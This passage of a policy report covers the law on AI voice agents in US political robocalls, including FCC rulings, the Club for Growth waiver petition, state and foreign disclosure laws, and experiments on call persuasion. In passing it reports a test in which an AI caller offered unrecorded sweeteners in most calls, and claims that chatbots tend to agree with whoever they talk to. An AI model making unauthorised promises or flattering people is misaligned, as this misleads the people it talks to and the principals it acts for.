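The FCC's test depends on who is speaking, regardless of who wrote the words. Squire Patton Boggs points out in *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) that the ruling does not require consent for text written by AI. A volunteer could therefore read out replies that a language model writes during the call without triggering the restriction on artificial voices, even though the voter would hear the same arguments as from an AI voice. It is less clear whether the restriction covers voice conversion,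 which the FCC did not address. A law-firm note on JD Supra interprets the ruling as depending on whether a real person is speaking in real time. With voice conversion, a real person is speaking, but the listener hears synthetic sound.

The FCC's ruling left much unchanged. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that it took effect at once because it only clarified existing rules. Political robocalls to cellphones had required consent for years, and Inside Political Law's *FCC Issues Enforcement Advisory on Political Telephone Calls* (2012) reports that the FCC reminded campaigns of this after complaints about such calls increased. The ruling kept the landline exemption and did not ban AI calls to people who have agreed to them. The FCC accepted that not everyone will be annoyed or deceived by AI calls, and said that people can choose whether to receive them.

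In *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that had wanted action on AI voices, thanked the FCC but thought the ruling was not enough to protect elections.

### What 10,000 unlawful calls could cost

Under the TCPA, a person who receives an unlawful robocall can sue for $500 per violation, or for their actual loss if that is greater. A court may triple the $500 to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. At those rates, 10,000 calls with one violation each would total between $5 million and $15 million.

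At the NIH health survey's cost of 75 cents a call, 10,000 AI conversations would cost $7,500. The lower total is more than 600 times that. A campaign that repeated Ashley's 1,000 completed calls today, to cellphones and without consent, would risk at least $500,000.

Few people go to court over a single call, and only three voters sued Kramer over the fake Biden message. Campaigns face a larger danger from class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone the campaign called. Plaintiffs would be able to use the calling software's logs and transcripts to count the calls and identify the numbers. State attorneys general can seek damages too, as Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, noted when the ruling came out. These lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent than FCC fines, which are hard to collect.

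### The 2024 proposal on disclosure

Someone who agreed to automated calls years ago may not expect an AI that argues with them. In August 2024 the FCC proposed to address this in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which has almost the same title as the FCC's ruling. Callers asking for consent would have to explain that it may cover AI-generated calls, and they would have to disclose at the start of each call that they were using AI.

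The second duty would have mattered most for political calls to landlines, which need no consent, so the caller has no earlier chance to mention AI. It would have had little effect on campaign texting, because the proposal covered AI-written texts only if an autodialler sent them, and campaigns use peer-to-peer systems partly so that their texts don't count as autodialled.

The FCC proposed to define an AI-generated call as one that uses machine learning or other "computational technology" to produce voice or text for the person called. Read literally, this might include an old-fashioned text-to-speech program that reads out the address of a polling place. The commission asked for views on the definition and on several practical matters:

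- whether consent that people had already given should remain valid
- whether the disclosure should include a special tone or a visual sign
- whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same caller.

It also proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. Without that exemption, someone who cannot speak might need a friend's consent before calling them.

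The American Association of Political Consultants (2024) opposed the proposal as overly broad and a threat to protected speech. It argued that voters might hang up during the disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. This is a fair concern for a 30-second recording that must already begin with the caller's identity, but Ashley disclosed that it was an AI in three words, "artificial intelligence volunteer". If many voters hung up on learning that the caller was an AI, that would also suggest they wanted to know.

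All five FCC commissioners, including Brendan Carr, now its chair, voted to put the proposal out for comment. Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024) reports that, in comments, consumer groups wanted rules aimed at the calls most likely to confuse people, while industry groups wanted no new rules for now. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a final rule.

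### Two Supreme Court decisions

The consultants' association had already tried to remove the consent rule for political calls. In 2015, Congress had exempted calls collecting debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government from the TCPA's ban on robocalls to cellphones. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the association argued that this exemption favoured debt collectors' speech over political speech, which made the whole ban unconstitutional.

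Six of the nine justices agreed that the debt collectors' exemption violated the First Amendment, but seven thought the right remedy was to strike out the exemption and keep the ban. The consultants had won their argument about unequal treatment, but the ban still applied to political callers.

The second decision, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), concerned fax advertisements, which the TCPA also restricts. During the lawsuit, the FCC ruled that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts treated that ruling as binding. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that such rulings do not bind district courts, which must interpret the TCPA themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

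A campaign sued over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC misread the word "artificial". This argument looks hopeless for a recorded voice clone, since a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. A campaign using a conversational agent might do slightly better by arguing that Congress in 1991 was concerned with machines that could not reply. The provision on home telephones refers to using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", and a conversation is arguably more than that. But the provision on cellphones, where campaigns most need relief, forbids making a call with an artificial voice and does not mention delivering a message.

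*McLaughlin* also limits how much the FCC could help campaigns. If the commission decided that conversational agents are not artificial voices, courts hearing private lawsuits would not have to accept that interpretation. An exemption would be safer for callers because Congress expressly gave the FCC the power to grant some exemptions.

### What Club for Growth asked for

The petition asks the FCC to let political callers who are not selling anything use recorded or synthetic voices, including AI voices, in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), published four days after the filing. The waiver would apply to all such callers, not only to Club for Growth.

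The group called its filing a petition for a waiver, but the FCC noted that it also seeks an exemption. The group needs both because the consent requirement is in both the commission's rules and the TCPA. An agency can waive its own rule for good reason, but it can set aside a statute only as far as Congress allows. For cellphones, the TCPA permits exemptions only for calls that are free to the recipient, under conditions that protect privacy.

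The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) sets out the conditions that Club for Growth proposed. They largely copy the landline rules, with at most three calls per caller in 30 days, an automated way to opt out and a do-not-call list that each caller keeps. The group also accepted that calls must be free to the recipient. That may be difficult to guarantee, because some prepaid customers pay by the minute and a campaign working from a purchased voter list would have trouble identifying them.

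None of these conditions would require callers to disclose that a voice is AI. If the FCC granted the petition without also adopting its own 2024 proposal, AI agents could call voters who had never consented to such calls, and FCC rules would not require the agents to disclose that they were AI.

The calls Club for Growth wants to make are robocalls by the FCC's definition, though the group has said they are not. The distinction would make some sense for a live conversation, but the group's request also covers recordings that cannot answer. Swenson (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, that political groups could expand both kinds of call.

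In the same notice, the FCC sought comment on another petition, in which Joe Shields asks it to rule that a peer-to-peer texting system is an autodialler if a "perfunctory human being" merely clicks to send thousands of messages an hour. Campaigns would then need consent for many of the texts they now send without it. The rules currently favour text over voice, and granting both petitions would reverse that.

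### The case for lifting the rule

Club for Growth argues that current TCPA rules "chill important political speech." The rules do make some political speech more expensive, because a campaign without consent must pay people or find volunteers to dial by hand. But it can still reach cellphones that way or by text, and it can use an AI voice to call anyone who has consented.

David McIntosh, the group's president, said that talking with a voter deserves no less constitutional protection than "a delivery update", according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), a later version of the Associated Press story. The FCC already exempts some calls to cellphones about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments.

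The existing exemptions do not depend on the importance of the subject, since they cover delivery notices, which few people would rank above political debate. The FCC attached narrow conditions to several of them in a 2015 order. A bank or clinic may call only the number that its customer or patient supplied, and a delivery company may call only the person expecting the package. Someone waiting for a parcel has a practical reason to want that call, whereas a campaign that bought a voter's number has no such connection with the voter.

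*Barr* also makes the argument risky in court. Judges who agreed that the FCC was unlawfully favouring delivery companies could cancel the delivery exemption and keep the consent rule for political callers. An exemption for political calls alone might also draw the same complaint from other callers. A charity warning people about a disease, for instance, could ask why its speech deserved less protection than a candidate's.

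The comparison with landlines is the better of the two. The FCC has allowed noncommercial robocalls to home landlines without consent since 1992. As households gave up their landlines, the exemption covered fewer and fewer voters, though nobody had decided to restrict political calls further. Club for Growth can reasonably say that its proposal would restore much of campaigns' earlier ability to robocall voters without consent, and Swenson reports that the group wants more uniform rules for that reason.

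Still, Congress deliberately treated landlines and cellphones differently, giving the FCC broad power to exempt noncommercial calls to homes and narrower power to exempt calls to cellphones. People also carry their cellphones to work, to bed and to the hospital, so an unwanted call can interrupt far more than it could in 1992. The FCC could also make the rules uniform by requiring consent for calls to landlines. When Congress passed the TCPA, it recorded that people found automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message".

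Club for Growth also says AI callers could reach voters in more languages. This is an advantage, since the AI caller Ashley could speak more than 20 languages and few campaigns have volunteers who speak that many. The consent rule makes these calls harder, because a campaign that has never spoken with a Vietnamese-speaking household is unlikely to have its permission to call. But the campaign can ask for permission in Vietnamese by text or post, or text its whole message, so the argument justifies a smaller exception than the group requested. The FCC could, for example, exempt one introductory call in the language a voter is known to prefer.

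Finally, the group argues that automated calls would make polls more accurate by reaching more people. Pollsters who rely on automated calls to landlines miss everyone who has only a cellphone. Access to cellphones would help if the people who answered resembled those who did not. It would help less if voters stopped answering unknown numbers because they were tired of the AI campaign calls that the exemption also allowed. Exempting only genuine surveys would avoid much of this problem, although campaigns might disguise persuasion as polling.

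### The case for keeping it

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told the Associated Press that the change would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". In a statement on 8 October, she warned of "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, supported the ruling on AI voices but also described the technology as a way to combat robocalls.

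The predicted flood of calls is plausible because the three-call limit applies to each caller separately. Rouzer (2026) makes this point in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the interests of low-income consumers. If 20 candidates, parties and outside groups each used their full allowance, a voter would receive 60 calls in 30 days. The cost would deter few of them, since at the Texas price of five cents per recorded call, a group could call a million cellphones for $50,000.

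Rouzer also objects that callers would have ten days to act on a request to stop. Under the proposed limits, a group that phoned someone on 25 October 2026 and was immediately told not to call again could still have made its two remaining calls before the polls opened on 3 November. Opting out would therefore offer the least protection just before an election, when campaigns call most. The FCC could fix this by requiring callers to stop immediately, which should be easy for automated systems, and by limiting the total number of political robocalls to each phone. A limit on the total would require rival campaigns to share a record of their calls, and nobody has proposed such a record.

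Tim Harper, who leads the elections team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, expects campaigns to "use this technology to target voters in deceptive ways". Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, warned that dropping the consent requirement just before an election would expose voters to deceptive AI calls. Senator Chuck Schumer said campaigns could use their opponents' voices to spread lies, according to Reuters, as cited in Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

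The consent rule applies equally to truthful and false calls because it was not designed to stop lies, and it did not deter Kramer. If the FCC granted the petition, laws against voter intimidation, misleading caller ID and, in some states, election deepfakes would still apply. A caller who ignores those laws would probably ignore the consent rule too.

But lack of consent is often the easiest violation to prove. Investigators need only show that someone used a machine voice to call a cellphone without the owner's consent, not what the caller intended or whether the message was false. The $5.1 million fine against Wohl and Burkman for their calls about voting by mail rested on this violation. If Club for Growth's proposed exemption had been in force in 2020, and their calls had met its conditions, the FCC would have needed a different case against them. This supports Harper's claim that the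 change could weaken a major deterrent.

The exemption could also help the scam PACs that the FBI describes, because registered ones could say that their appeals are political. Under the present rule, such a committee breaks the law as soon as its AI calls a cellphone without consent. Under the exemption, the authorities might have to show that the appeal itself was fraudulent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FCC that there was no workable definition to rely on. Registered committees that spend donations mostly on themselves would be hard to classify under any definition.

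Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, was particularly concerned about live conversations, in which an AI agent could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate a voter with incomplete information. The freight-rate test gives some support to the concern about false promises, since GPT-Live mentioned unrecorded sweeteners in most of its calls. Rouzer adds that chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which could push people towards extreme views.

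These faults would also affect voters who had consented, so they are reasons to regulate what AI agents say to anyone they call. Consent still makes some difference because it reduces the number of conversations and, in the FCC's view, leaves people better prepared to be cautious. Harper's privacy concern is closer to the rule's purpose. Someone who answers an unexpected call may not know that the agent is collecting data from the conversation or what the campaign will do with it. Club for Growth's proposed conditions address how often people are called, but not the recording or reuse of conversations.

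### "Zero plans" to act

The deadline for comments was 5 October and the deadline for replies was 19 October, 15 days before the election. Swenson reported that the FCC could rule as early as late October, and critics feared that its Republican majority would hurry. According to Token Runner, an FCC spokesperson told Reuters on 19 October that the commission had "zero plans" to act on the petition. Token Runner found no order in the FCC's public file on 28 October.

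The FCC also appears to have made no decision since the election on 3 November. For now, the objections about timing and Club for Growth's reason for urgency have both lapsed. But "zero plans" is not a denial, and the FCC can leave a petition open for years or take it up again before another election. Until it grants an exemption, a campaign must get consent before using an AI voice to call cellphones.

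## Laws that make AI callers say what they are

A campaign needs consent to call a cellphone with an AI voice. In the US, what the voice must tell the person who answers depends mainly on state law, because the FCC has not adopted the disclosure rule it proposed in 2024.

Lawmakers have created three easily confused disclosure duties. A caller may have to disclose that the voice is synthetic, that the caller is a machine, or who paid for the call. A volunteer who speaks through voice-conversion software has a synthetic voice but is not a machine. Mayor Adams' calls in New York could have named the city as their sponsor without revealing that software was speaking. Ashley introduced itself to Pennsylvania voters as an AI and named the campaign it was calling for.

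### Louisiana's Act 559

Louisiana's Act 559 is one of the few laws written for AI in campaign calls. The governor signed it on 29 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB639* (2026).

The act adds to the Louisiana Legislature's 2008 statute *Telephone campaign communications; disclosure*, which requires calls that expressly support or oppose a candidate, an elected official or a ballot measure to state who paid for or authorised them. The duty does not apply to unpaid callers who phone people they know, or to polls of fewer than 1,500 completed calls averaging more than two minutes. Callers may claim to represent a candidate only with the candidate's written approval, and the secretary of state must receive a copy before the calls begin.

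Louisiana's Act 559 covers calls "created using artificial intelligence" in the voice of a public figure. The final text, Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 639* (2026), requires such a call to begin with a clear and understandable disclosure that it was created using AI, but does not prescribe the wording. The act refers to "any telephone call or automated call", so a live conversation with an AI voice agent should count too, although a law firm's summary, Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), describes this as a rule for robocalls.

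The definition of a public figure includes politicians, celebrities and even a person who is "not a household name" but is at the centre of a public controversy. The act makes no exception for people who agreed to have their voices copied, so a governor who orders a clone of his own voice must disclose it. It is less clear whether the act covers clones of dead leaders' voices, as in the Jayalalithaa calls in India, because the definition describes public figures in the present tense.

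The main gap concerns invented voices. Ashley could phone Louisiana voters without mentioning AI and still comply with Act 559, provided the voice did not resemble a public figure's. The 2008 statute would require Ashley to name the campaign, but not to disclose that it is a machine. An earlier version of the bill may have gone further. Louisiana Legislature's *Digest* (2026) summarises that version as requiring disclosure whenever AI created a campaign call, and the *Digest*'s abstract does not mention public figures.

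The required message is also ambiguous. A voter who hears the governor's voice say "this call was created using artificial intelligence" might think that the governor recorded a script written by a chatbot. The disclosure would be more useful if the law required callers to say that the speaker was not the governor.

The act applies to anyone who makes a call or causes someone else to make it. In a case like the fake Biden call, this would cover both Steve Kramer, who ordered the calls, and the robocall company he hired. Phone companies, cloud providers and other internet services are not liable for content that someone else provides. The seller of a voice agent might claim this protection, but the agent composes its replies during the call, so a court might not accept that the campaign provided them.

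The state's Board of Ethics can impose a civil fine of up to $2,500 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for each later one. The act doesn't specify whether a violation is one call or a whole calling campaign. For 10,000 calls made without the required disclosure, the maximum fine would be $2,500 if the board treated them as one violation and almost $50 million if it counted each call.

Act 559 would have added little in a case like Kramer's. Louisiana's 2008 statute would already have prohibited his call, because it implied that it came from Biden, who had not approved it. The new duty matters most for clones that politicians have approved, which were the main kind in India's 2024 election.

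### Deepfake laws in other states

Many more states regulate election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of candidates. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counted Maryland as the thirtieth state in May 2026. Louisiana followed in June with a separate law, Act 806, which requires electioneering material to disclose AI-made content that portrays a candidate, according to AAF Shreveport-Bossier, a local advertising association. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, updated on 21 October, now lists 31 states, not counting Hawaii, where a court struck down the law, and Massachusetts, whose law has expired.

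Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) gives a lower figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted 29 states with laws in effect in August. The count left out California and Hawaii because courts had permanently blocked laws there. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, while Maryland bans them all year.

Neither count shows how many states regulate AI callers. Public Citizen's tracker does not list Act 559, and a Pennsylvania bill that covers only audio deepfakes, introduced in February 2025, has not passed.

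Vermont's deepfake law is an awkward fit for phone calls. Act 75, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), took effect on 5 March 2026 and applies during the 90 days before an election. It covers synthetic media that injures a candidate's reputation, or that shows someone trying to sway the result with materially false information. Anyone who knowingly distributes such media must include a 19-word statement that it "has been manipulated or generated by digital technology" and depicts something that did not happen. Audio recordings must include the statement at the beginning, at the end, and at least every two minutes in between.

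The act probably applies to robocalls because they play audio recordings, although it doesn't mention phone calls. At 150 words a minute, reading the statement twice would take about 15 seconds, or half of a 30-second call. The act probably doesn't cover a live AI conversation, which is not a recording in the ordinary sense. It probably also doesn't cover a voice clone that a candidate has approved, unless the clone gives voters false information. Most violations carry a fine of up to $1,000, but a repeat violation within five years can carry a fine of $10,000.

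A Tennessee law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires a spoken disclosure at the start and end of audio advertisements, according to *Tennessee HB 1513*, a summary by PRIA, a company that tracks legislation. BillTrack50's *TN HB1513* (2026) says the law covers political advertisements that depict a candidate doing or saying something that did not happen. A violation is a misdemeanor, and the candidate can sue. Neither summary mentions phone calls. A Tennessee bill that failed in 2024 named "automated telephone calls" and would have applied to any political message made with AI, according to LegiScan's *Tennessee 2023 SB2386 Draft*.

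Congressional candidates in Tennessee's 6th District soon ran AI advertisements and argued that the state's law did not apply to a race for federal office, NewsChannel 5 reported. The law does not address whether it covers federal races. One of the candidates, Johnny Garrett, had voted for the law as a state representative.

California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. Such bots must therefore disclose that they are machines, but the law was written for websites and apps, so it does not clearly cover ordinary phone calls. A 2024 California law, AB 2905, covers calls that play recorded messages. The state already required a live person to introduce such a message and ask whether the listener wanted to hear it. That person must now also disclose if the message uses an AI-generated voice.

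### The EU and Brazil

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. A company that supplies an AI system for direct interaction with people must design it to tell them, by the time the interaction begins, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, including a deepfake voice, to disclose that the content is artificial. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate EU regulation on political advertising deals with who paid for the advertising.

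Article 50 would require a caller like Ashley to reveal that it was an AI, even though its voice was invented. A recorded message in a politician's cloned voice doesn't interact with anyone, but the deepfake duty would apply to it. The table compares how the state and EU rules would treat these two kinds of call.

| Law | Must a live agent with an invented voice disclose AI? | Must a recorded clone that the politician approved disclose AI? |
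|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, Act 559 | No | Yes |
| Vermont, Act 75 | No | Only if it gives voters false information |
| Tennessee, 2026 law | No | Unclear |
| California, 2018 bot law | Probably not | No |
| California, 2024 law on recorded calls | Unclear | Yes |
| EU, Article 50 | Yes | Yes |

Rules that Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted in February 2024 require campaigns to disclose when they use chatbots or avatars to communicate with voters. Campaigns also may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person, even if that person agrees. The conversational clone of Shakti Singh Rathore that Jadoun tried to build in India would therefore be illegal in a Brazilian campaign, even if labeled. Brazil also bans campaigning by telemarketing, so the rule on simulated conversations matters mainly for messaging apps.

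### Why Hawaii's law fell

American disclosure laws must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel or forbid speech. On 30 January 2026, federal judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's election-deepfake law after a challenge by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts political content online. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of the governor, including one of him holding a sign that said "Satire and parody require labels."

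Hawaii's law applied from February of each election year until the general election. It forbade anyone to distribute realistic fake media about candidates or ballot questions in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The maker could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, which in audio had to come at the beginning and end. Media created from existing recordings also had to cite the originals, so a robocall with a cloned voice might have needed to name the speeches used to make the clone.

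Park explained the decision in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Because the law applied only to speech about elections and treated broadcasters differently from other speakers, it had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The disclaimer did not make the law constitutional, because forcing people to add a message also regulates what they say. Park quoted a California ruling that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke".

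Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but found that the state had not shown that less restrictive methods, such as answering false content with facts or teaching people to recognise deepfakes, would fail. The state's own expert agreed that education would help and objected mainly that it would take more resources. Hawaii also had laws against defamation and against false information about how to vote, and offered no evidence that these were inadequate.

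The law was also too broad and too vague. "Digital technology" could include almost any edit to a picture, and the state's lawyers conceded that the law covered a private message seen by one person. The law didn't require actual harm, so officials would have had to judge whether a post created a reckless risk of changing votes. Park thought they might judge this according to their own political views.

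Hawaii's law would have covered phone calls because it applied to information conveyed "by any means". The narrower laws in other states often leave it unclear whether they cover calls.

In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as an important victory for satire. The decision doesn't bind courts in Louisiana, and Act 559 would be easier to defend. The act applies only to calls, requires one short disclosure and does not depend on anyone guessing how a call will affect votes. But it too compels political speech because of what a call contains, and it has no exception for parody.

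Park's preferred remedies also work less well for calls. An opponent can reply under a misleading post, but a robocall reaches people privately, and the person it impersonates may not know what it said. The fake Biden call was discovered within minutes, largely because it displayed Kathleen Sullivan's number. A state defending a disclosure rule for calls could argue that it cannot rely on other fake calls being exposed this way.

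California has lost similar cases. In October 2024 a judge blocked one of its election-deepfake laws after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies on YouTube (Fortune, 2024). In August 2025 a federal judge struck down another, which required social media platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Public Citizen's tracker lists a new California law, AB 502, from September 2026.

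A duty to say who paid is easier to defend in court. In *Testimony In Opposition to TN House Bill 1513*, written for the free-market R Street Institute, McIsaac (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has accepted such disclosures in some campaign advertising, but argues that a deepfake label is different because it concerns the substance of the message. A duty to disclose that the caller is a machine may fall somewhere in between. If it applied to every AI caller, political or not, a state could argue that it did not single out political speech. But it would still compel political callers to say something, so a court might apply strict scrutiny.

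### Federal attempts to override the states

State laws also face pressure from the federal government. In 2025 a House committee took up a budget provision that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, as Public Citizen warned at the time. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges to block them.

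When Maryland's law passed in May 2026, Public Citizen said the administration and some Republicans in Congress were still seeking to override state rules without providing federal protection against deepfakes. No such override appears to have become law. Depending on its wording, an override might cancel state laws about AI, such as Act 559, but leave in place Louisiana's 2008 requirement to disclose who paid for a campaign call, which applies to every such call whether or not it uses AI.

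### How people react to disclosure

Disclosure might protect voters, but it might also make them think less of a campaign that uses AI honestly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied this with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. They asked participants to imagine a campaign contacting them about a political issue they considered highly important. The imagined contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade.

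Participants then gave their views on six matters:

- whether they would take part
- whether the contact threatened their freedom to form their own opinions
- whether it was acceptable
- whether it would have a positive impact
- whether they would avoid campaign contact in future
- what they thought of the organisation behind it.

People in the UK and the US judged AI outreach more harshly than human outreach on every measure except willingness to take part. They also judged persuasive outreach more harshly than informational outreach, on all six measures in the UK and five in the US.

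Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people resist open attempts at persuasion because they want to make up their own minds, and that they may dislike AI outreach because they expect a political conversation to involve someone with convictions who can answer for what they say. Any canvasser faces the first reaction, but the second gives campaigns a reason to hide that a caller is a machine. A law requiring every AI caller to disclose that it is a machine would at least stop honest campaigns from losing out to those that hid it.

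The experiment tested imagined contact with a chatbot, so nobody heard a voice, received a call or had a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch defend this approach by arguing that most people will learn about AI outreach from the news before they encounter it. The results are good evidence about the reputation of AI outreach, but weaker evidence about how people would respond to a real call, where a fluent agent might win some of them over and one that misheard them might confirm their dislike.

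A voter might think less of a campaign for using AI but still accept its argument. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). If this also holds for calls, a disclosure would tell people they were talking to an AI but would not protect them from a misleading argument.

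Studies of advertisements have found that labels reduce trust. A New York University team led by Scott Brennen tested the disclaimers that states require and found that they hurt candidates who used generative AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which opposed the FCC's disclosure proposal, reached a similar conclusion with a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions in one version, and the other used no AI. Participants saw one version, with or without a disclaimer, and recorded their reactions as they watched. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the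 advertisement made without AI. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many people missed those in small type. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the drop, and political consultants have a commercial interest in lighter rules.

Still, the result for the advertisement without AI suggests that people were reacting to the label itself. The disclaimer said the advertisement had been "manipulated or generated" by AI, and "manipulated" sounds like an accusation. Vermont's required disclaimer uses the same word. Louisiana's act lets a campaign choose more neutral wording, such as a sentence saying that software is speaking the candidate's words in Vietnamese.

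Lost trust is a good result when the message is false. EPIC argues that disclosure puts people on notice and helps them check what they have heard. But disclosure can also reduce trust in honest callers, and it will affect only callers who obey the law. McIsaac warns that people used to labels may put more trust in whatever lacks one. On the phone this could help scammers, because a voter who expects every AI caller to announce itself may assume an unannounced voice is human.

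A spoken disclosure is also harder to miss than small type, and at the start of a call it gives people an easy chance to hang up, as political consultants warned the FCC. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people disapproved of AI outreach but were not clearly less willing to take part in it, which is slightly reassuring for the consultants. But agreeing to an imagined chat in a survey takes much less patience than staying on the phone with a machine.

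## What experiments on phone calls show about persuasion

A campaign loses little when a disclosure makes some voters hang up if the call would not have influenced them anyway. Researchers have tested campaign calls on real voters since the 1950s and know a fair amount about recordings and human callers, but much less about AI callers.

Most of these experiments measure turnout, because American states record who voted but not whom they voted for. Researchers have to use precinct totals or surveys to find out whether a call changed someone's choice of candidate.

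*Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2017) lists a 1954 test on 220 voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which phone calls appeared to raise turnout by 18 percentage points, and a 1984 test on 60 students in Ohio that found an increase of 23 points. Later experiments on tens of thousands of people did not find effects this large. Small early studies of AI callers could overstate effects in the same way.

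In the stronger studies, researchers randomly choose whom the campaign calls. They then compare everyone on the calling list, including people who never picked up, with everyone kept off it. If the campaign reaches 10% of its list and turnout is 0.2 percentage points higher across the whole list than among people kept off it, the effect on the people reached is 2 percentage points.

### Governor Perry's recorded endorsement

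The Texas robocalls of 2006 were about as likely to work as a recording can be. Don Willett, whom Governor Rick Perry had appointed to the state Supreme Court the year before, faced a challenger in the Republican primary. Perry, who was very popular with Republicans, recorded an endorsement, and Willett's campaign sent it to likely voters who strongly supported the governor. The calls went out between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. on the day before the vote, in the hope of reaching answering machines. They reached 85% of their targets, 54% by machine and 31% live.

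J-PAL describes two experiments that ran at the same time. The first covered 1,597 precincts, each with between 100 and 700 targeted households. The campaign called all the targets in 815 precincts, chosen at random, and none in the other 782. The researchers could therefore study vote choice as well as turnout, since precinct totals are public even though individual ballots are secret. In the second experiment, they assigned individual households in the remaining precincts. According to the trial registration that J-PAL lists, there were 105,270 voters in the group to call and 65,657 in the comparison group.

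Neither turnout nor Willett's margin changed by a statistically significant amount, although both estimates leaned in the direction the campaign wanted.

The household experiment's groups were so large that chance alone would rarely produce a turnout difference of much more than half a percentage point. If Perry's message had raised turnout by a full point, the researchers would very probably have seen it. A similar result from a few hundred people would mean very little, because chance could easily hide a large effect. The finding on vote choice is less firm because precinct totals vary for many reasons and include people the campaign did not call. J-PAL also mentions some evidence that Willett gained votes on his opponent.

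In a later experiment, reported in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, Kling and Stratmann (2022) tested partisan recordings in the 2014 midterms and did find a tiny effect, three additional votes for every 1,000 people called. Three extra calls raised this to seven, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in a group that was due to get six calls. The Texas household experiment could not have reliably detected an effect of 0.3 points, so the two studies don't really conflict. Even an effect this small may be worth buying, since at the Texas price of five cents a call, calling 1,000 people once costs $50, or about $17 per extra vote.

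The Texas result is probably a fair guide to voice clones that a politician has approved, since a clone of Perry could hardly have been more convincing than Perry himself. It is a less reliable guide to the Indian clones, because they also greeted voters by name.

### Hurried callers and chatty ones

Human callers can do better than recordings, but often they don't. J-PAL's *Do Phone Calls Increase Voter Turnout in the United States?* describes a 1998 experiment by Alan Gerber and Donald Green with 17,100 registered voters in West Haven, Connecticut. A commercial firm made nonpartisan calls over the last three days of the campaign. Callers urged people to vote out of civic duty, for the sake of their neighbourhood or because the election might be close, and asked some of them to promise to vote, but none of this raised turnout.

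The firm also phoned some people about donating blood, and they voted at about the same rate as people who had heard an appeal to vote. People whom the callers reached, on either subject, voted more often than people they couldn't reach, because people who answer the phone are more likely to vote in the first place. A company selling AI calls therefore can't show that they raise turnout by citing high turnout among the voters its agent spoke with.

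Gerber, Green and colleagues repeated the test in Iowa and Michigan in 2002, with 60,000 people assigned to be called and more than a million in the comparison group. They estimated one extra vote for every 280 conversations. Gerber and Green attribute such weak results partly to how commercial phone banks work, since clients pay by the number of people reached and a caller can complete about 50 calls an hour.

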